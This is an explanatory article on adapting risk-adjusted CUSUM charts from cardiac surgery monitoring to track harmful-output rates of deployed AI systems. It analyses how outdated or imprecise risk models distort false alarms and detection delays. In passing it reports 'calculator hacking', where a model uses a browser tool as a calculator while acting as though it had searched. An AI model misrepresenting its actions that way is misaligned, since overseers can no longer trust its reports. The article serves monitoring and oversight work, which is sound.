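# Outdated and Imprecise Risk Models in Risk-Adjusted Charts of AI Harm Rates

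## What does a risk-adjusted harm chart compare, and what must its risk model get right?

A risk-adjusted harm chart monitors an AI system in use by comparing the number of harmful outputs it produces with the number expected from the requests it received. The chart raises an alarm when the excess builds up. The method began in industrial quality control and took its present form in surgery, where hospitals use it to track deaths after operations. The expected number comes from a risk model, a formula that analysts fit to past traffic and that gives each new request a probability of a harmful output. The formula is imprecise from the start because past traffic is limited, and it goes out of date as users, products and AI models change. Nearly all the theory and field evidence on these errors concerns surgeons and hospitals, so much of what is claimed about AI systems is still based on reasoning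 rather than direct evidence.

### Why a raw harm rate misleads

Suppose a chatbot's ordinary requests lead to a harmful output 5 times in 100,000, and its risky requests (about weapons, say) 500 times in 100,000. If 2% of requests are risky, the overall rate is about 15 per 100,000. If a news event raises the risky share to 6%, the overall rate rises to about 35 per 100,000, although the system handles any request just as it did before.

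*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment with a change of this sort. A small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered benchmark questions, and from step 200 the experimenters introduced harder ones, chosen because a different model had got them wrong. The monitored model did not change, but its error rate rose, and the monitor, which did not adjust for difficulty, raised an alarm. That alarm is correct if the aim is to detect whether users are getting worse answers, but false if the aim is to detect whether the model has deteriorated. A count of errors cannot show whether the model got worse or the questions got harder.

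*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) develops a risk-adjusted chart using records from one UK cardiac surgery centre, which covered 6,994 operations between 1992 and 1998 and 461 deaths within 30 days (6.6%). Each patient had a Parsonnet score, which combines risk factors known before the operation, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and a chart of raw outcomes signalled around March 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their colleagues, but they were operating on lower-risk patients. Just before the end of 1994, the raw outcomes of an experienced surgeon with sicker patients had signalled worse performance. Both signals disappeared when the chart adjusted for each patient's risk, which removed the reason to investigate either result.

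### How the chart scores a request

For every request the chart needs an expected risk p, the probability of a harmful event given what the operator knows before the system answers. A harmful event is one output that a reviewer or classifier judges harmful under a fixed definition. Steiner and colleagues obtained their risks by logistic regression, which writes the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), as a weighted sum of predictors. They fitted it to the 2,218 operations of 1992 and 1993, 143 of which ended in death, and only the Parsonnet score X survived their selection of predictors:

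log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 X

(The article prints the coefficient as 0.77, which must be a misprint, since only 0.077 reproduces the reported risks of 2.5% for a patient with a score of 0 and 86% for one with a score of 71.) For an AI system, the predictors might be the topic of the request, its language, the length of the conversation or earlier warnings on the account.

At each request the chart weighs two hypotheses. One is that the odds of harm are those of the risk model. The other is that they are R times as high, which makes the probability of harm Rp/(1 − p + Rp). Write y = 1 if the output is harmful and y = 0 if it is not. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is then the request's score:

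W = y log R − log(1 − p + Rp)

The chart adds these scores into a running sum that never falls below zero:

C = max(0, previous C + W)

This is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It is called a Bernoulli CUSUM because each outcome is a yes or a no. The analyst sets R to the size of deterioration that is most important to detect; Steiner and colleagues used R = 2, a doubling of the odds. The floor at zero keeps a long run of good outcomes from delaying the detection of a later deterioration.

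With R = 2, a harmless output scores −log(1 + p) and a harmful one scores 0.693 − log(1 + p). The seven requests below have invented risks, far higher than those of real traffic, to make the arithmetic easy to see.

| Request | Expected risk p | Harmful? | Score W | Running sum C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | no | −0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | no | −0.182 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | yes | +0.683 | 0.683 |
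| 4 | 0.02 | no | −0.020 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.20 | no | −0.182 | 0.481 |
| 6 | 0.05 | no | −0.049 | 0.432 |
| 7 | 0.01 | no | −0.010 | 0.422 |

The harmful output on request 3 raises the sum a lot because harm was unlikely there. If that request had carried an expected risk of 50%, the same output would have scored only 0.288, and the sum would have fallen to 0.027 by request 7. A harmless answer lowers the sum more when harm was more likely, so the answer to request 5 takes off 0.182, while the answer to request 7 takes off almost nothing.

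Every harmful output adds the same amount, log R, to the sum. The risk model affects the sum only through the deduction, log(1 − p + Rp), which applies to every request whether or not harm follows. Over a long run, the sum rises when harmful outputs add more than the deductions remove. If the expected risks are too low, the deductions are too small and the sum drifts upward even when nothing is wrong with the system. If they are too high, the deductions are too large and offset part of the rise caused by a real deterioration.

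The usual measure of such a mismatch is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the true harm rate divided by the rate the risk model predicts. It equals 1 when the model is right and the system is unchanged, and fairly small departures from 1 can change the false-alarm rate substantially. In the table, the expected risks add up to 0.50 and one harmful event occurred, so the estimated O/E is 2, though a single event is very weak evidence.

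### The control limit and the run length

The chart signals when C reaches a control limit, h. A system is in control while harm occurs at the rate its operator accepts as the baseline. Even an in-control system will eventually reach any limit by chance, so the usual 5% error rate makes no sense for a chart that runs indefinitely. Statisticians instead use the average run length (ARL), the mean number of requests until a signal. The ARL should be long when the system is in control, because it is then the average spacing of false alarms, and short when the system is out of control, because it is then the average delay in detection. Raising h increases the ARL in both cases.

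For the cardiac centre, a limit of 4.5 gave an in-control ARL of about 9,600 operations, or one false alarm in nine years at the centre's pace. If the odds of death doubled, the chart took 215 operations on average to signal. A simpler chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths, with its limit set to the same in-control ARL, took 485 operations. The first chart signals sooner because it uses log-likelihood-ratio scores, which give the shortest delay for the shift the analyst has specified among charts with equal in-control ARL.

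To set the limit, Steiner and colleagues divided the range from 0 to h into about 250 small steps and calculated the probability of moving from each step to every other with the next patient. They then used these probabilities in a set of linear equations to find the ARL. The probabilities depend on the expected risks and the mix of patients, so an error in the risk model distorts both the scores and the limit they are compared with.

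*Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes* (Steiner, Cook and Farewell, 2001) expresses the delay before a signal as an expected number of excess deaths, which is the rise in the death rate multiplied by the out-of-control average run length (ARL). An operator can compare that number with the number of surgeons who would be investigated because of false alarms.

In statistical quality control, Phase I is the past data used to fit the risk model and set the limit, and Phase II is the live monitoring that follows. At the cardiac centre, Phase I covered 1992 and 1993, and Phase II covered the next five years. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which documents a software package for such charts, includes a worked example with the same two phases. Its baseline comes from the first year's patients, and its chart then monitors a single hospital and is tuned to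 detect an odds ratio of 2.

### What the risk model has to get right

The overall harm rate is the sum, over types of request, of each type's share of traffic multiplied by its risk. The chart should detect changes in the risk of a given request and ignore changes in the shares, which are changes in the request mix. In the chatbot example, when the risky share went from 2% to 6%, the expected rate would have risen from 15 to 35 along with the observed rate, and O/E would have stayed at 1. If the shares had stayed the same while both risks doubled, the observed rate would have reached 30 against an expected 15. This assumes that the risk model has the right risk for each type, and it can be wrong in three ways.

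The risk model may rest on too little data. Coefficients estimated from a Phase I sample differ from the true ones by chance, and this estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. To gauge its effect, Steiner and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of 2,218 patients from the 1992–93 records, refitted the model to each, and reran the charts for the following five years. For the trainees, the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles never touched a limit. For the experienced surgeon, the top of the band briefly crossed the alarm line in mid-1995, so at least 5% of the refitted models would have raised an alarm that the original did not. They called their conclusions "relatively robust", which seems fair for these two charts, but the model was fitted to data with 143 deaths, and many monitors will have fewer events. Jones and Steiner (2012) later studied this error in *Assessing the effect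 of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*. *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* reports the literature's conclusion that control charts in general perform less predictably when their parameters are estimated than when they are known.

The model may also have the wrong form or lack a variable that matters, and then more data of the same kind will not help. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the patient's coronary arteries. Steiner and colleagues defend both omissions because surgeons judge these factors themselves, and a surgeon who rated every patient as difficult would always seem to do better than predicted. A developer who both runs the AI system and decides which requests count as risky could inflate the expected risk in the same way. A missing variable can also make a change in the mix of requests look like a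 decline in the system. If the model classifies a request only as chemistry, and the proportion of chemistry questions from people looking for poisons doubles, the expected risk stays the same while harm rises. Simulation can separate the effects of a wrong form from those of too little data. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) sets out a procedure for charts of survival times. The procedure is to choose a true model, simulate a Phase I sample from it, fit a model of the right or the wrong form, set the limit, then run the chart many times on fresh data from the true model and compare its false alarms with the intended number.

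The remaining source of error is an outdated model. A model that was accurate when fitted can be wrong a year later because the relation between requests and harm has changed, either gradually or suddenly. The cardiac example applied coefficients from 1992–93 to patients treated up to 1998. More things can drift for a language model than for a hospital. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists six: prompts, user populations, the documents a system retrieves, its tools, its refusal policy and the model itself.

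### From surgery to AI outputs

The same algebra works for AI harms, since the score needs only a yes-or-no outcome and a probability, but the rates can be much lower. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT traffic across 20 categories. Per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies), there were 322 cases of fabricated facts, 110 of disallowed sexual content and 3.7 of unsafe answers on self-harm. Cardiac deaths ran at about 6,600 per 100,000 operations, some 1,800 times the rate of unsafe answers on self-harm. At these rates, about 10 uneventful operations offset the score of one death, while it takes about 19,000 harmless answers to offset one unsafe answer on self-harm.

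Rarer harms take proportionally longer to detect. The cardiac chart needed 215 operations to detect doubled odds of death, and at the baseline rate about 14 deaths would be expected in that many operations. If a self-harm chart needed the same number of expected events, it would take roughly 380,000 graded turns. That is feasible, given that Williams and colleagues drew on about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks of March 2026. With doubled odds, those 380,000 turns would contain about 14 excess harmful answers, but if graders see only 1% of all turns, users will have received about 1,400.

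Labels are also less reliable for AI harms than for deaths. Whether a patient died within 30 days is rarely in dispute, whereas a classifier or a reviewer has to decide whether an AI output is harmful. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the last turn of each conversation. Because these events are so rare, small grading errors greatly distort the count. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000 adds 10 false events per 100,000, nearly three times the measured self-harm rate. An update to the grader can then look like a change in the system. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found a related limit in a different kind of monitor, which halts a single conversation when a classifier's safety score drops too low. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set when it used a classifier trained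 for the task, but fewer than 80% when it used a general-purpose classifier on conversations in which people deliberately attacked the model.

Unlike surgical patients, some AI users rephrase a request until the AI system makes a mistake. One person's twenty attempts are not independent requests, but the run-length calculation assumes they are.

A chart may also have much less time to observe an AI model than a surgeon. The cardiac chart followed surgeons for five years against a fixed risk model. OpenAI's conversations with GPT-5.1 came from a four-week window, 12 November to 9 December 2025, and those with GPT-5.2 began two days later. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful output rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000. A new release is thus often the change that a chart should test, but it also shortens the time available to collect a Phase I sample for any one model. Even within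 a single deployment, weekly rates often changed by more than the difference between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing system prompts (its standing instructions to the model) during those weeks, so changes in traffic may not be the cause.

As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a risk-adjusted chart of its harm rates. The comparison by Williams and colleagues comes closest. Before a release, they take conversations with the previous model, regenerate the last reply with the new one, and grade the results to forecast a rate for each category. After release, they measure the real rate. Some forecasts were accurate, such as violent wrongdoing at 15.9 per 100,000 both forecast and observed, but others were not. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, had an observed rate of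 35.2 against a forecast of 1.7, an O/E of about 21.

This is a single comparison per category, with no running sum, no control limit and no expected risk for the individual request. Its reference point is also different, because the forecast comes from the new model's own replies. A ratio of 1 therefore means that OpenAI predicted the rate correctly, though the rate may still be twice the previous model's. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for these forecasts, and says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Expected rates with errors of that size would be an unreliable baseline for a chart meant to detect a doubling.

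## What does an error in the expected risk do to the chart?

A 10% error in the expected risks is enough to double or halve the number of false alarms, because it changes how far the running sum moves on an average request.

### The average score

Let e be the risk that the model assigns to a request and c the O/E ratio, so the true probability of harm is ce. When harm is rare, the deduction for each request is very nearly (R − 1)e, and harmful outputs add ce log R per request on average. The average score is therefore about

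mean score = e × (c log R − (R − 1))

When risk varies across the traffic, e is the average expected risk and c is the total number of harmful outputs divided by the total number expected. Only these totals matter when harms are rare.

With R = 2 and an accurate model (c = 1), the mean score is −0.307e. The sum drifts downward and spends most of its time near zero. As c rises the drift weakens, and it disappears at

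c = (R − 1) / log R

which is 1.44 for R = 2 and 1.23 for R = 1.5. Beyond that point the sum climbs on average, and the chart will soon signal even if the AI system is exactly as good as it was when the analyst fitted the model. At a ratio of 1.44 the chart's two hypotheses fit the data equally well. A model that is 50% too low is not among the options, so the evidence for it counts as evidence that harm has doubled.

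### From the average score to false alarms

Below the threshold, the sum can reach the limit h only through an unlucky cluster of harmful outputs. Such clusters become exponentially rarer as h rises, at a speed given by an exponent k. To find k, one looks for the value at which the average of exp(kW) equals 1, where W is the score of a request. For rare harms this reduces to

c(R^k − 1) = k(R − 1)

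With an accurate model k is 1 for every R. The average run length is then approximately

ARL = (exp(kh) − kh − 1) / |k × mean score|

The table gives approximate results from this formula for a chart with R = 2 and h = 4.5. They do not come from a published study. Run lengths are in expected events, the number of harmful outputs that the risk model predicts for the period. If the model predicts 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, one expected event corresponds to 10,000 requests.

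| O/E before any deterioration | Exponent k | ARL with the system unchanged | False alarms, relative to plan | ARL once true harm has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.88 | 4,960 | 0.06 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 1,610 | 0.17 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 619 | 0.45 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 275 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 79 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 1.3 | 0.30 | 50 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.11 | 25 | 11 | 3.8 |

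A ratio of 1.1 halves the in-control ARL, a ratio of 1.2 cuts it by about 70%, and a ratio of 0.9 more than doubles it. When the ratio is close to 1, each 1% of error changes the in-control ARL by 7 or 8%.

The formula assumes that the sum lands exactly on the limit h. A harmful output raises the sum by 0.69 at once and usually carries it past h, so true run lengths are longer. When the model is accurate, an exact solution for rare harms gives a run length of 351 expected events instead of 275. The ratios change little. For O/E of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 they are 2.4, 0.48 and 0.26, compared with 2.2, 0.51 and 0.29 in the table. The formula is therefore a fair guide to how much a given error affects the chart, but a poor way to set a limit. It is even less accurate where harm is common. At the cardiac centre, where about 6.4% of patients died, it gives an in-control ARL of about 4,300 operations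 for the limit of 4.5, well below the figure from careful computation.

In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) recomputed the centre's ARL and got 7,388 operations, where Steiner and colleagues had reported about 9,600 for the same data, risk model and limit. Wittenberg used a better rounding rule and up to 80,000 grid steps instead of their 250, and the result matched 100 million simulated runs. Going by the table, a risk model that understated risk by about 4% would have shortened the run length by as much as the coarse grid overstated it, so an operator who checks the risk model closely should check the ARL software too.

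*Risk-Adjusted Control Charts for Health Care Monitoring* (Albers, 2011) cites 1997 work by Chen, Connelly and Mantel in which a 10% bias in the estimated failure rate raises the false-alarm rate by 30 to 90%. The table's increase of roughly 100% for an O/E of 1.1 lies just outside that range. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Chen and colleagues studied two other charts for rare events, the sets and cuscore techniques. But they are of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that the sensitivity to a biased baseline is not limited to the CUSUM.

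The effect of a 10% error also depends on the chart's design. A chart tuned to a smaller deterioration, R = 1.5, with its limit lowered to 3.42 to keep the same in-control ARL, loses 55% of its run length at an O/E of 1.1, compared with 49% for R = 2. The height of the limit matters more. Suppose a service grades a million requests a day and the model expects 100 harmful outputs among them. A limit of 4.5 would then bring a false alarm about every three days, so the operator would want a higher one. At h = 8, the formula gives one false alarm in 97 days if the model is accurate, but one in 22 days if O/E is 1.1. The error more than quadruples false alarms here, whereas it only doubles them at the surgeons' limit. Operators with heavy traffic therefore need the most accurate models, though they also have the most data to build them.

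### Risks that are too low and risks that are too high

The last two columns of the table show a tradeoff. When the model understates risk, the chart catches a real deterioration a little sooner but also raises more false alarms. With an O/E of 1.2, it catches the deterioration only about three expected events sooner and raises three and a half times as many false alarms.

When the model overstates risk, false alarms become rare, but the chart takes longer to detect real deteriorations. With an O/E of 0.7, a doubling of harm raises the ratio to 1.4, still below 1.44, so the sum keeps drifting downward after the system has become twice as harmful. The chart does signal eventually, after about 34 expected events instead of the 9 an accurate model would need, but only because a chance cluster of harmful outputs pushes the sum over the limit. The sum drifts downward after a doubling for any O/E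 below 0.72, which is half of 1.44. In this range, the delay grows exponentially with the limit h, whereas with an accurate model it grows roughly in proportion to h.

People are more likely to notice expected risks that are too low than ones that are too high. Risks that are too low cause repeated false alarms, which take up investigators' time, and sooner or later somebody will question the model. When the risks are too high, the chart doesn't signal, so it looks the same as it would if the system were healthy.

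One partial safeguard is to run a second chart for improvement, as Steiner and colleagues did for their surgeons with R = 1/2, a halving of the odds of death. The threshold formula gives 0.72 for R = 1/2 as well, so a model that overstates risk so much that a doubling produces no upward drift also makes the improvement chart drift towards a signal. An operator who sees an unexplained improvement should consider whether the expected risks are too high before crediting the developers. The safeguard is slow for smaller errors. At an O/E of 0.8, the improvement chart has no drift towards its limit, although the main chart already takes twice as many expected events to detect a doubling.

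OpenAI's pre-release forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so about half were off by more. An operator might use such a forecast as the expected rate for a new model, which has no past traffic. Suppose a harm has a true rate of 10 per 100,000 and the chart uses R = 2 and h = 4.5. With the correct expected rate, false alarms come about every 2.75 million requests, and the chart detects a doubling after about 91,000. If the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5, false alarms come about every 370,000 requests. If it is too high by the same factor, the chart takes about 290,000 requests to detect a doubling.

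A change in how outputs are graded has the same effect as a wrong expected risk. If an updated grader began flagging one harmless turn in 10,000, O/E for unsafe answers on self-harm would rise to 3.7, and the chart would signal after roughly 70,000 graded turns.

### A wrong level and a wrong slope

So far the error has been in the level of risk, wrong by the same proportion for every request. In a logistic regression, this is an error in the constant term. Moving the constant in the cardiac model from −3.68 to −3.58 would raise every patient's predicted odds of death by about 10%. This kind of error shows up in the overall O/E once there are enough harmful events to estimate that ratio.

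A slope error is a mistake in how much the predicted risk differs between requests. Typically, the predicted risks vary too little, so they are too high for safe requests and too low for dangerous ones. These errors can cancel, leaving an overall O/E of 1 even though the predicted risk is wrong for almost every request.

Suppose ordinary requests lead to harm 10 times per 100,000 and risky ones 100 times, but the risk model's rates are 12 and 82. In the table below, the system never changes, and the ARLs are in requests, again for R = 2 and h = 4.5.

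| Ordinary / risky share of traffic | True rate per 100,000 | Modelled rate per 100,000 | O/E | ARL with this model | ARL with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% / 3% | 12.7 | 14.1 | 0.90 | 4.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 90% / 10% | 19.0 | 19.0 | 1.00 | 1.45 million | 1.45 million |
| 70% / 30% | 37.0 | 33.0 | 1.12 | 370,000 | 740,000 |

A slope error in the risk model produces a level error when the request mix changes. If the analyst fitted the model when 10% of traffic was risky, the chart works as designed while that share holds. If the share rises to 30%, O/E rises to 1.12 and false alarms come twice as often as they would with an accurate model. (The ARL falls somewhat even with an accurate model, because riskier traffic produces harmful events faster.) If the share falls to 3%, the chart gives half as many false alarms as it would with an accurate model, but it detects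 a real deterioration more slowly.

Chance can easily produce such a model. A sample of 500,000 past requests at the 90/10 mix should contain about 45 harmful outputs from ordinary requests and 50 from risky ones. If the counts were 54 and 41 by chance, the estimated risks would be exactly 12 and 82 per 100,000. Each count is about 1.3 standard deviations from its expected value, which is not unusual. The total would still be 95, so the overall count would look normal. Chance errors in fitted models are also common in simulations of charts for survival times. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), a chart meant to have a 10% probability of a false alarm met that target in only about 60% of cases when its parameters came from a limited sample.

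The overall O/E on the fitting data can't reveal errors in the expected risk. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic regression with a constant term, makes the expected events in the sample add up to the observed ones, so even a bad model has an O/E of 1 there. Checking new traffic, separately for low-risk and high-risk requests, is informative but needs many events. In the example, a second sample of 500,000 requests would show an O/E of about 0.83 for ordinary requests and 1.22 for risky ones, but with about 45 to 50 events in each group, chance alone could produce gaps nearly that large.

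Albers derives the same result algebraically for a different chart, which counts the patients seen until a set number of failures has occurred. The error in each category's risk affects the chart in proportion to that category's share of the expected failures in current traffic. A category that was rare in the past data has a poorly estimated risk, but its small weight offsets this as long as it stays rare. If it becomes common, the poor estimate gets a large weight. This is a concern for AI systems, because the requests that are rare in past traffic and may suddenly become common (a new jailbreak, a topic in the news) are often the ones most likely to lead to harm.

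### A wrong curve

A model can also have the right average slope but the wrong shape. The cardiac model assumes that each extra point on the Parsonnet score multiplies a patient's odds of death by about 1.08, whether the score goes from 2 to 3 or from 60 to 61. If that is untrue, the model's risk estimates will be further off for some scores than for others.

Knoth, Wittenberg and Gan (2019), in *Risk‐adjusted CUSUM charts under model error*, studied this problem by raising the risk score to a power, δ, in the logistic regression. A δ of 1 gives the ordinary model. Values below 1 make risk rise more steeply at low scores and flatten out at high ones, and values above 1 do the reverse. They proposed two ways to estimate δ from the data, and then calculated how the in-control ARL changes when the true δ differs from the one in the model. For some patient mixes the chart was robust to the wrong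 exponent, and for others the false-alarm rate doubled. Wittenberg reports that they used the centre's own patients and two artificial mixes, one that left out patients with no other health conditions and one that left out patients below the median risk score.

An O/E of 1.1 also doubles the false-alarm rate in the first table, so the wrong curve can raise false alarms as much as a 10% error in level. The effect depends on the mix, as the two-category example suggests, because errors in different parts of the curve cancel for one group of patients and add up for another. A demonstration that a chart tolerates a misfitted model therefore holds only for the mix on which it was tested, and an AI operator would have to repeat the analysis on their own traffic before relying on the reassuring half of this result.

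Simulations that break the chart's assumptions on purpose also call for care, because their results depend on the chosen mix of patients. *Performance of risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts when some assumptions are not met* (Hussein, Kasem and colleagues, 2017) lets the risk factor follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Wittenberg objects that this distribution suits whole-number scores but often fits real ones poorly. Scores at the cardiac centre averaged 8.9. A Poisson distribution with that average has a standard deviation of 3, while the distribution that Wittenberg fitted to the actual patients has a standard deviation of about 10. A Poisson mix therefore contains very few patients at either extreme, for whom a wrong slope or curve does the most harm. A chart that looked robust in such a simulation might not be robust at the cardiac centre, and would be even less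 likely to be robust in chatbot traffic, where a small group of requests can be a hundred times as risky as the rest.

An analyst can test a particular model without assuming any distribution. RDocumentation's *racusum_arl* describes a function that computes run lengths in vlad, a free package for the statistical language R. The user supplies the frequency of each risk score, the model's risk for that score, and the true risk. If the third column repeats the model's risks, the function returns the ARL the chart is supposed to have. If it holds the death rate observed at each score, the function returns the ARL the chart would have if those observed rates were the true ones. The difference between the two ARLs shows how much the model's misfit changes the frequency of false alarms, which is more useful to an operator than a general test of fit.

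The test's weak point is that its observed rates are unreliable when based on few cases or rare events. Few patients at the cardiac centre scored above 45, so a single death there can move the rate for a score from 0 to 50%. With AI harms at a few per 100,000, nearly every narrow group of requests would have no harmful outputs, and the test would then assign those requests zero risk. An operator would have to pool requests into a few broad risk groups with dozens of events in each, and could not detect any error within a group.

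## How much past data does the risk model need?

A risk model's precision depends on how many harmful events its Phase I data contain. The number of requests matters only because an operator has to label many of them to find a few harmful outputs. About 100 events are enough to estimate the overall harm rate to within 10%, but an error of that size can double or halve a chart's false alarms. For the chart to behave roughly as designed, an operator therefore needs several hundred events, or a control limit high enough to allow for the uncertainty.

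### Why events matter more than requests

When harm is rare and outputs are independent, the number of harmful events D in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation of the count is √D, so the relative error of the estimated rate is

√D / D = 1 / √D

The number of requests does not appear in the formula, so a hundred harmful outputs give a rate with the same relative precision whether they come from ten thousand requests or ten million. The table shows how many labelled requests it takes to reach a given precision at two harm rates. The lower rate is that of unsafe answers on self-harm, which Williams and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 traffic.

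| Relative error (one standard deviation) | Harmful events needed | Requests at 10 harms per 100,000 | Requests at 3.7 harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 250,000 | 680,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 million | 2.7 million |
| 5% | 400 | 4 million | 10.8 million |
| 2% | 2,500 | 25 million | 68 million |

The same sample can be large enough to measure common harms but too small for rare ones. If OpenAI graded one turn from each of its roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, it would expect to find about 2,250 fabricated facts, enough to estimate their rate with a relative error of about 2%. It would expect only 26 unsafe answers about self-harm, so the relative error for that rate would be about 20%.

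The rule also assumes independent events, and persistent users break that assumption. If 100 harmful outputs come from 20 people who each succeeded five times, the relative error is 22%, the same as for 20 independent events.

### Jones and Steiner's simulations

Jones and Steiner measured how sampling error in Phase I affects a risk-adjusted CUSUM. They used the 6,994 UK heart operations that Steiner and colleagues had charted, and treated those patients, with a logistic model fitted to them, as the truth. Under that truth a limit of 2.71 gives an in-control ARL of about 1,000 operations, and the chart takes about 110 operations to detect a doubling of the odds of death. They then repeated four steps:

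1. Draw a Phase I sample at random from the 6,994 patients.
2. Estimate the patient mix and the risk model from the sample.
3. Find the limit that would give an ARL of 1,000 if those estimates were correct.
4. Calculate the ARL that this limit gives under the true mix and the true risk model.

They did this 1,000 times for each of five sample sizes. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

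| Patients | Deaths | Limit | True in-control ARL | ARL after odds double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 50 | 2.71 (0.11) | 1,008 (131.5) | 110 (5.7) |
| 1,520 | 100 | 2.72 (0.074) | 1,011 (89.2) | 110 (3.8) |
| 2,280 | 151 | 2.72 (0.061) | 1,016 (73.6) | 110 (3.1) |
| 3,040 | 201 | 2.72 (0.053) | 1,015 (64.4) | 110 (2.7) |
| 3,800 | 250 | 2.72 (0.047) | 1,014 (56.8) | 110 (2.4) |

With 50 deaths, the limits ranged from 2.25 to 3.01 and the true ARL from 564 to 1,420. A hospital that planned for one false alarm per 1,000 operations could get one every 564. The delay in detecting a doubling varied less, from 86 to 125 operations, a difference that Jones and Steiner estimated at three additional deaths.

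They also changed the death rate while keeping the sample at 1,520 patients. At a rate of 3.5%, the samples contained 54 deaths on average, and the standard deviation of the ARL was 125.9. It was almost the same for 760 patients with 50 deaths, so doubling the number of patients while adding hardly any deaths barely helped. At a rate of 12.2%, with 185 deaths, the standard deviation fell to 60.5.

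Differences between patients added little to the estimation error. When every patient had the same 6.6% risk, leaving only one number to estimate, the standard deviation was 79.7, compared with 89.2 for the real mix. Restricting the sample to patients with Parsonnet scores of 20 or less left about 70 deaths and a standard deviation of 103, roughly what 70 deaths would give in the full group. Jones and Steiner conclude that uncertainty about the overall event rate is the main part of the estimation error. This suggests that an AI operator needs only slightly more data to fit a risk model with several predictors than to estimate a single overall rate, provided the request mix is stable.

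### The estimated risks also enter the scores

In the procedure Jones and Steiner describe, the estimated model only sets the limit, and step 4 uses the true model. A real operator doesn't have the true model, so the live chart scores every request with the estimated risks. The same estimation error then affects both the limit and the scores, and both effects push the ARL in the same direction. For example, if a Phase I sample has too few deaths by chance, the limit is too low and the deductions are too small, both of which shorten the ARL.

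Their numbers fit this reading. If the estimated death rate is 10% too low, the analyst expects 59 deaths in 1,000 operations instead of 66, and picks a limit that a correctly scored chart reaches on average once per 59 expected deaths. At the true rate, 59 deaths take about 900 operations. An error in the limit alone therefore changes the ARL by about the same percentage as the error in the rate. With 100 deaths in the past data, the standard deviation of the ARL should be about 100 operations, and they found 89. With 250 deaths it should be about 63, and they found 57.

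The spread is much larger when the scores are also wrong, as the earlier O/E table showed for a limit of 4.5. The effect is weaker but still large at a limit near 2.7. The last two columns below are approximations from the same run-length formula, adjusted so that an accurate model gives an ARL of 1,000 operations. They do not come from a published study.

| Deaths in Phase I | Published SD of the ARL (limit only) | True ARL if the estimated rate is one SD too low | True ARL if it is one SD too high |
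|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 131.5 | 520 | 1,980 |
| 100 | 89.2 | 630 | 1,620 |
| 250 | 56.8 | 740 | 1,350 |

About a third of Phase I samples would give an ARL outside these ranges. Even 250 deaths leave more uncertainty than the published figures indicate for 50 deaths.

Jones and Steiner's teaching example shows the same thing. A sample of 1,000 patients overstates the risk in all three risk groups, so the limit comes out at 3.2 instead of 3.0 and the true ARL is 1,200 instead of 1,000. If the chart also used the overstated risks in its scores, the formula would give an ARL of about 2,900.

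The size of the target also matters. In Jones and Steiner's results, the standard deviation stays near 9% of the target whether the target is 500, 1,000 or 1,500 operations. But with estimated scores, the percentage grows as the limit rises, which is a disadvantage for large AI services because they need high limits. These services would also collect events quickly, however. One with 100 harmful outputs a day would reach 400 in four days if it labeled all its traffic.

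Simulations that score with estimated parameters do show the wider spread. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* includes a CUSUM for normally distributed measurements, with the mean and standard deviation estimated from 50 past observations and a target ARL of 100. The true ARL was below 50 in more than 20% of the simulated cases. In Jones and Steiner's smallest samples, the worst of 1,000 charts still had 56% of its target ARL. The comparison is loose because the two charts monitor different kinds of data, but it is consistent with the table.

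### The average chart and the chart one has

In Jones and Steiner's results, the mean true ARL is close to 1,000 at every sample size, even with 50 deaths. That mean is taken over many hypothetical Phase I samples, but an operator has only one. Statisticians call the average over all possible Phase I samples the unconditional ARL, and the ARL of a chart built from one particular sample the conditional ARL.

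The two can lead to opposite decisions. For example, two hospitals with 50 deaths each might have true ARLs of 520 and 1,980. Their average is 1,250, above the target of 1,000, so an analyst correcting the average would lower the limit. The first hospital, which already has too many false alarms, would then have more. The *Guaranteed Conditional Performance* simulations showed this effect for normal data. The correction to the average was small, and it produced more short ARLs because a few very long ones raise the mean.

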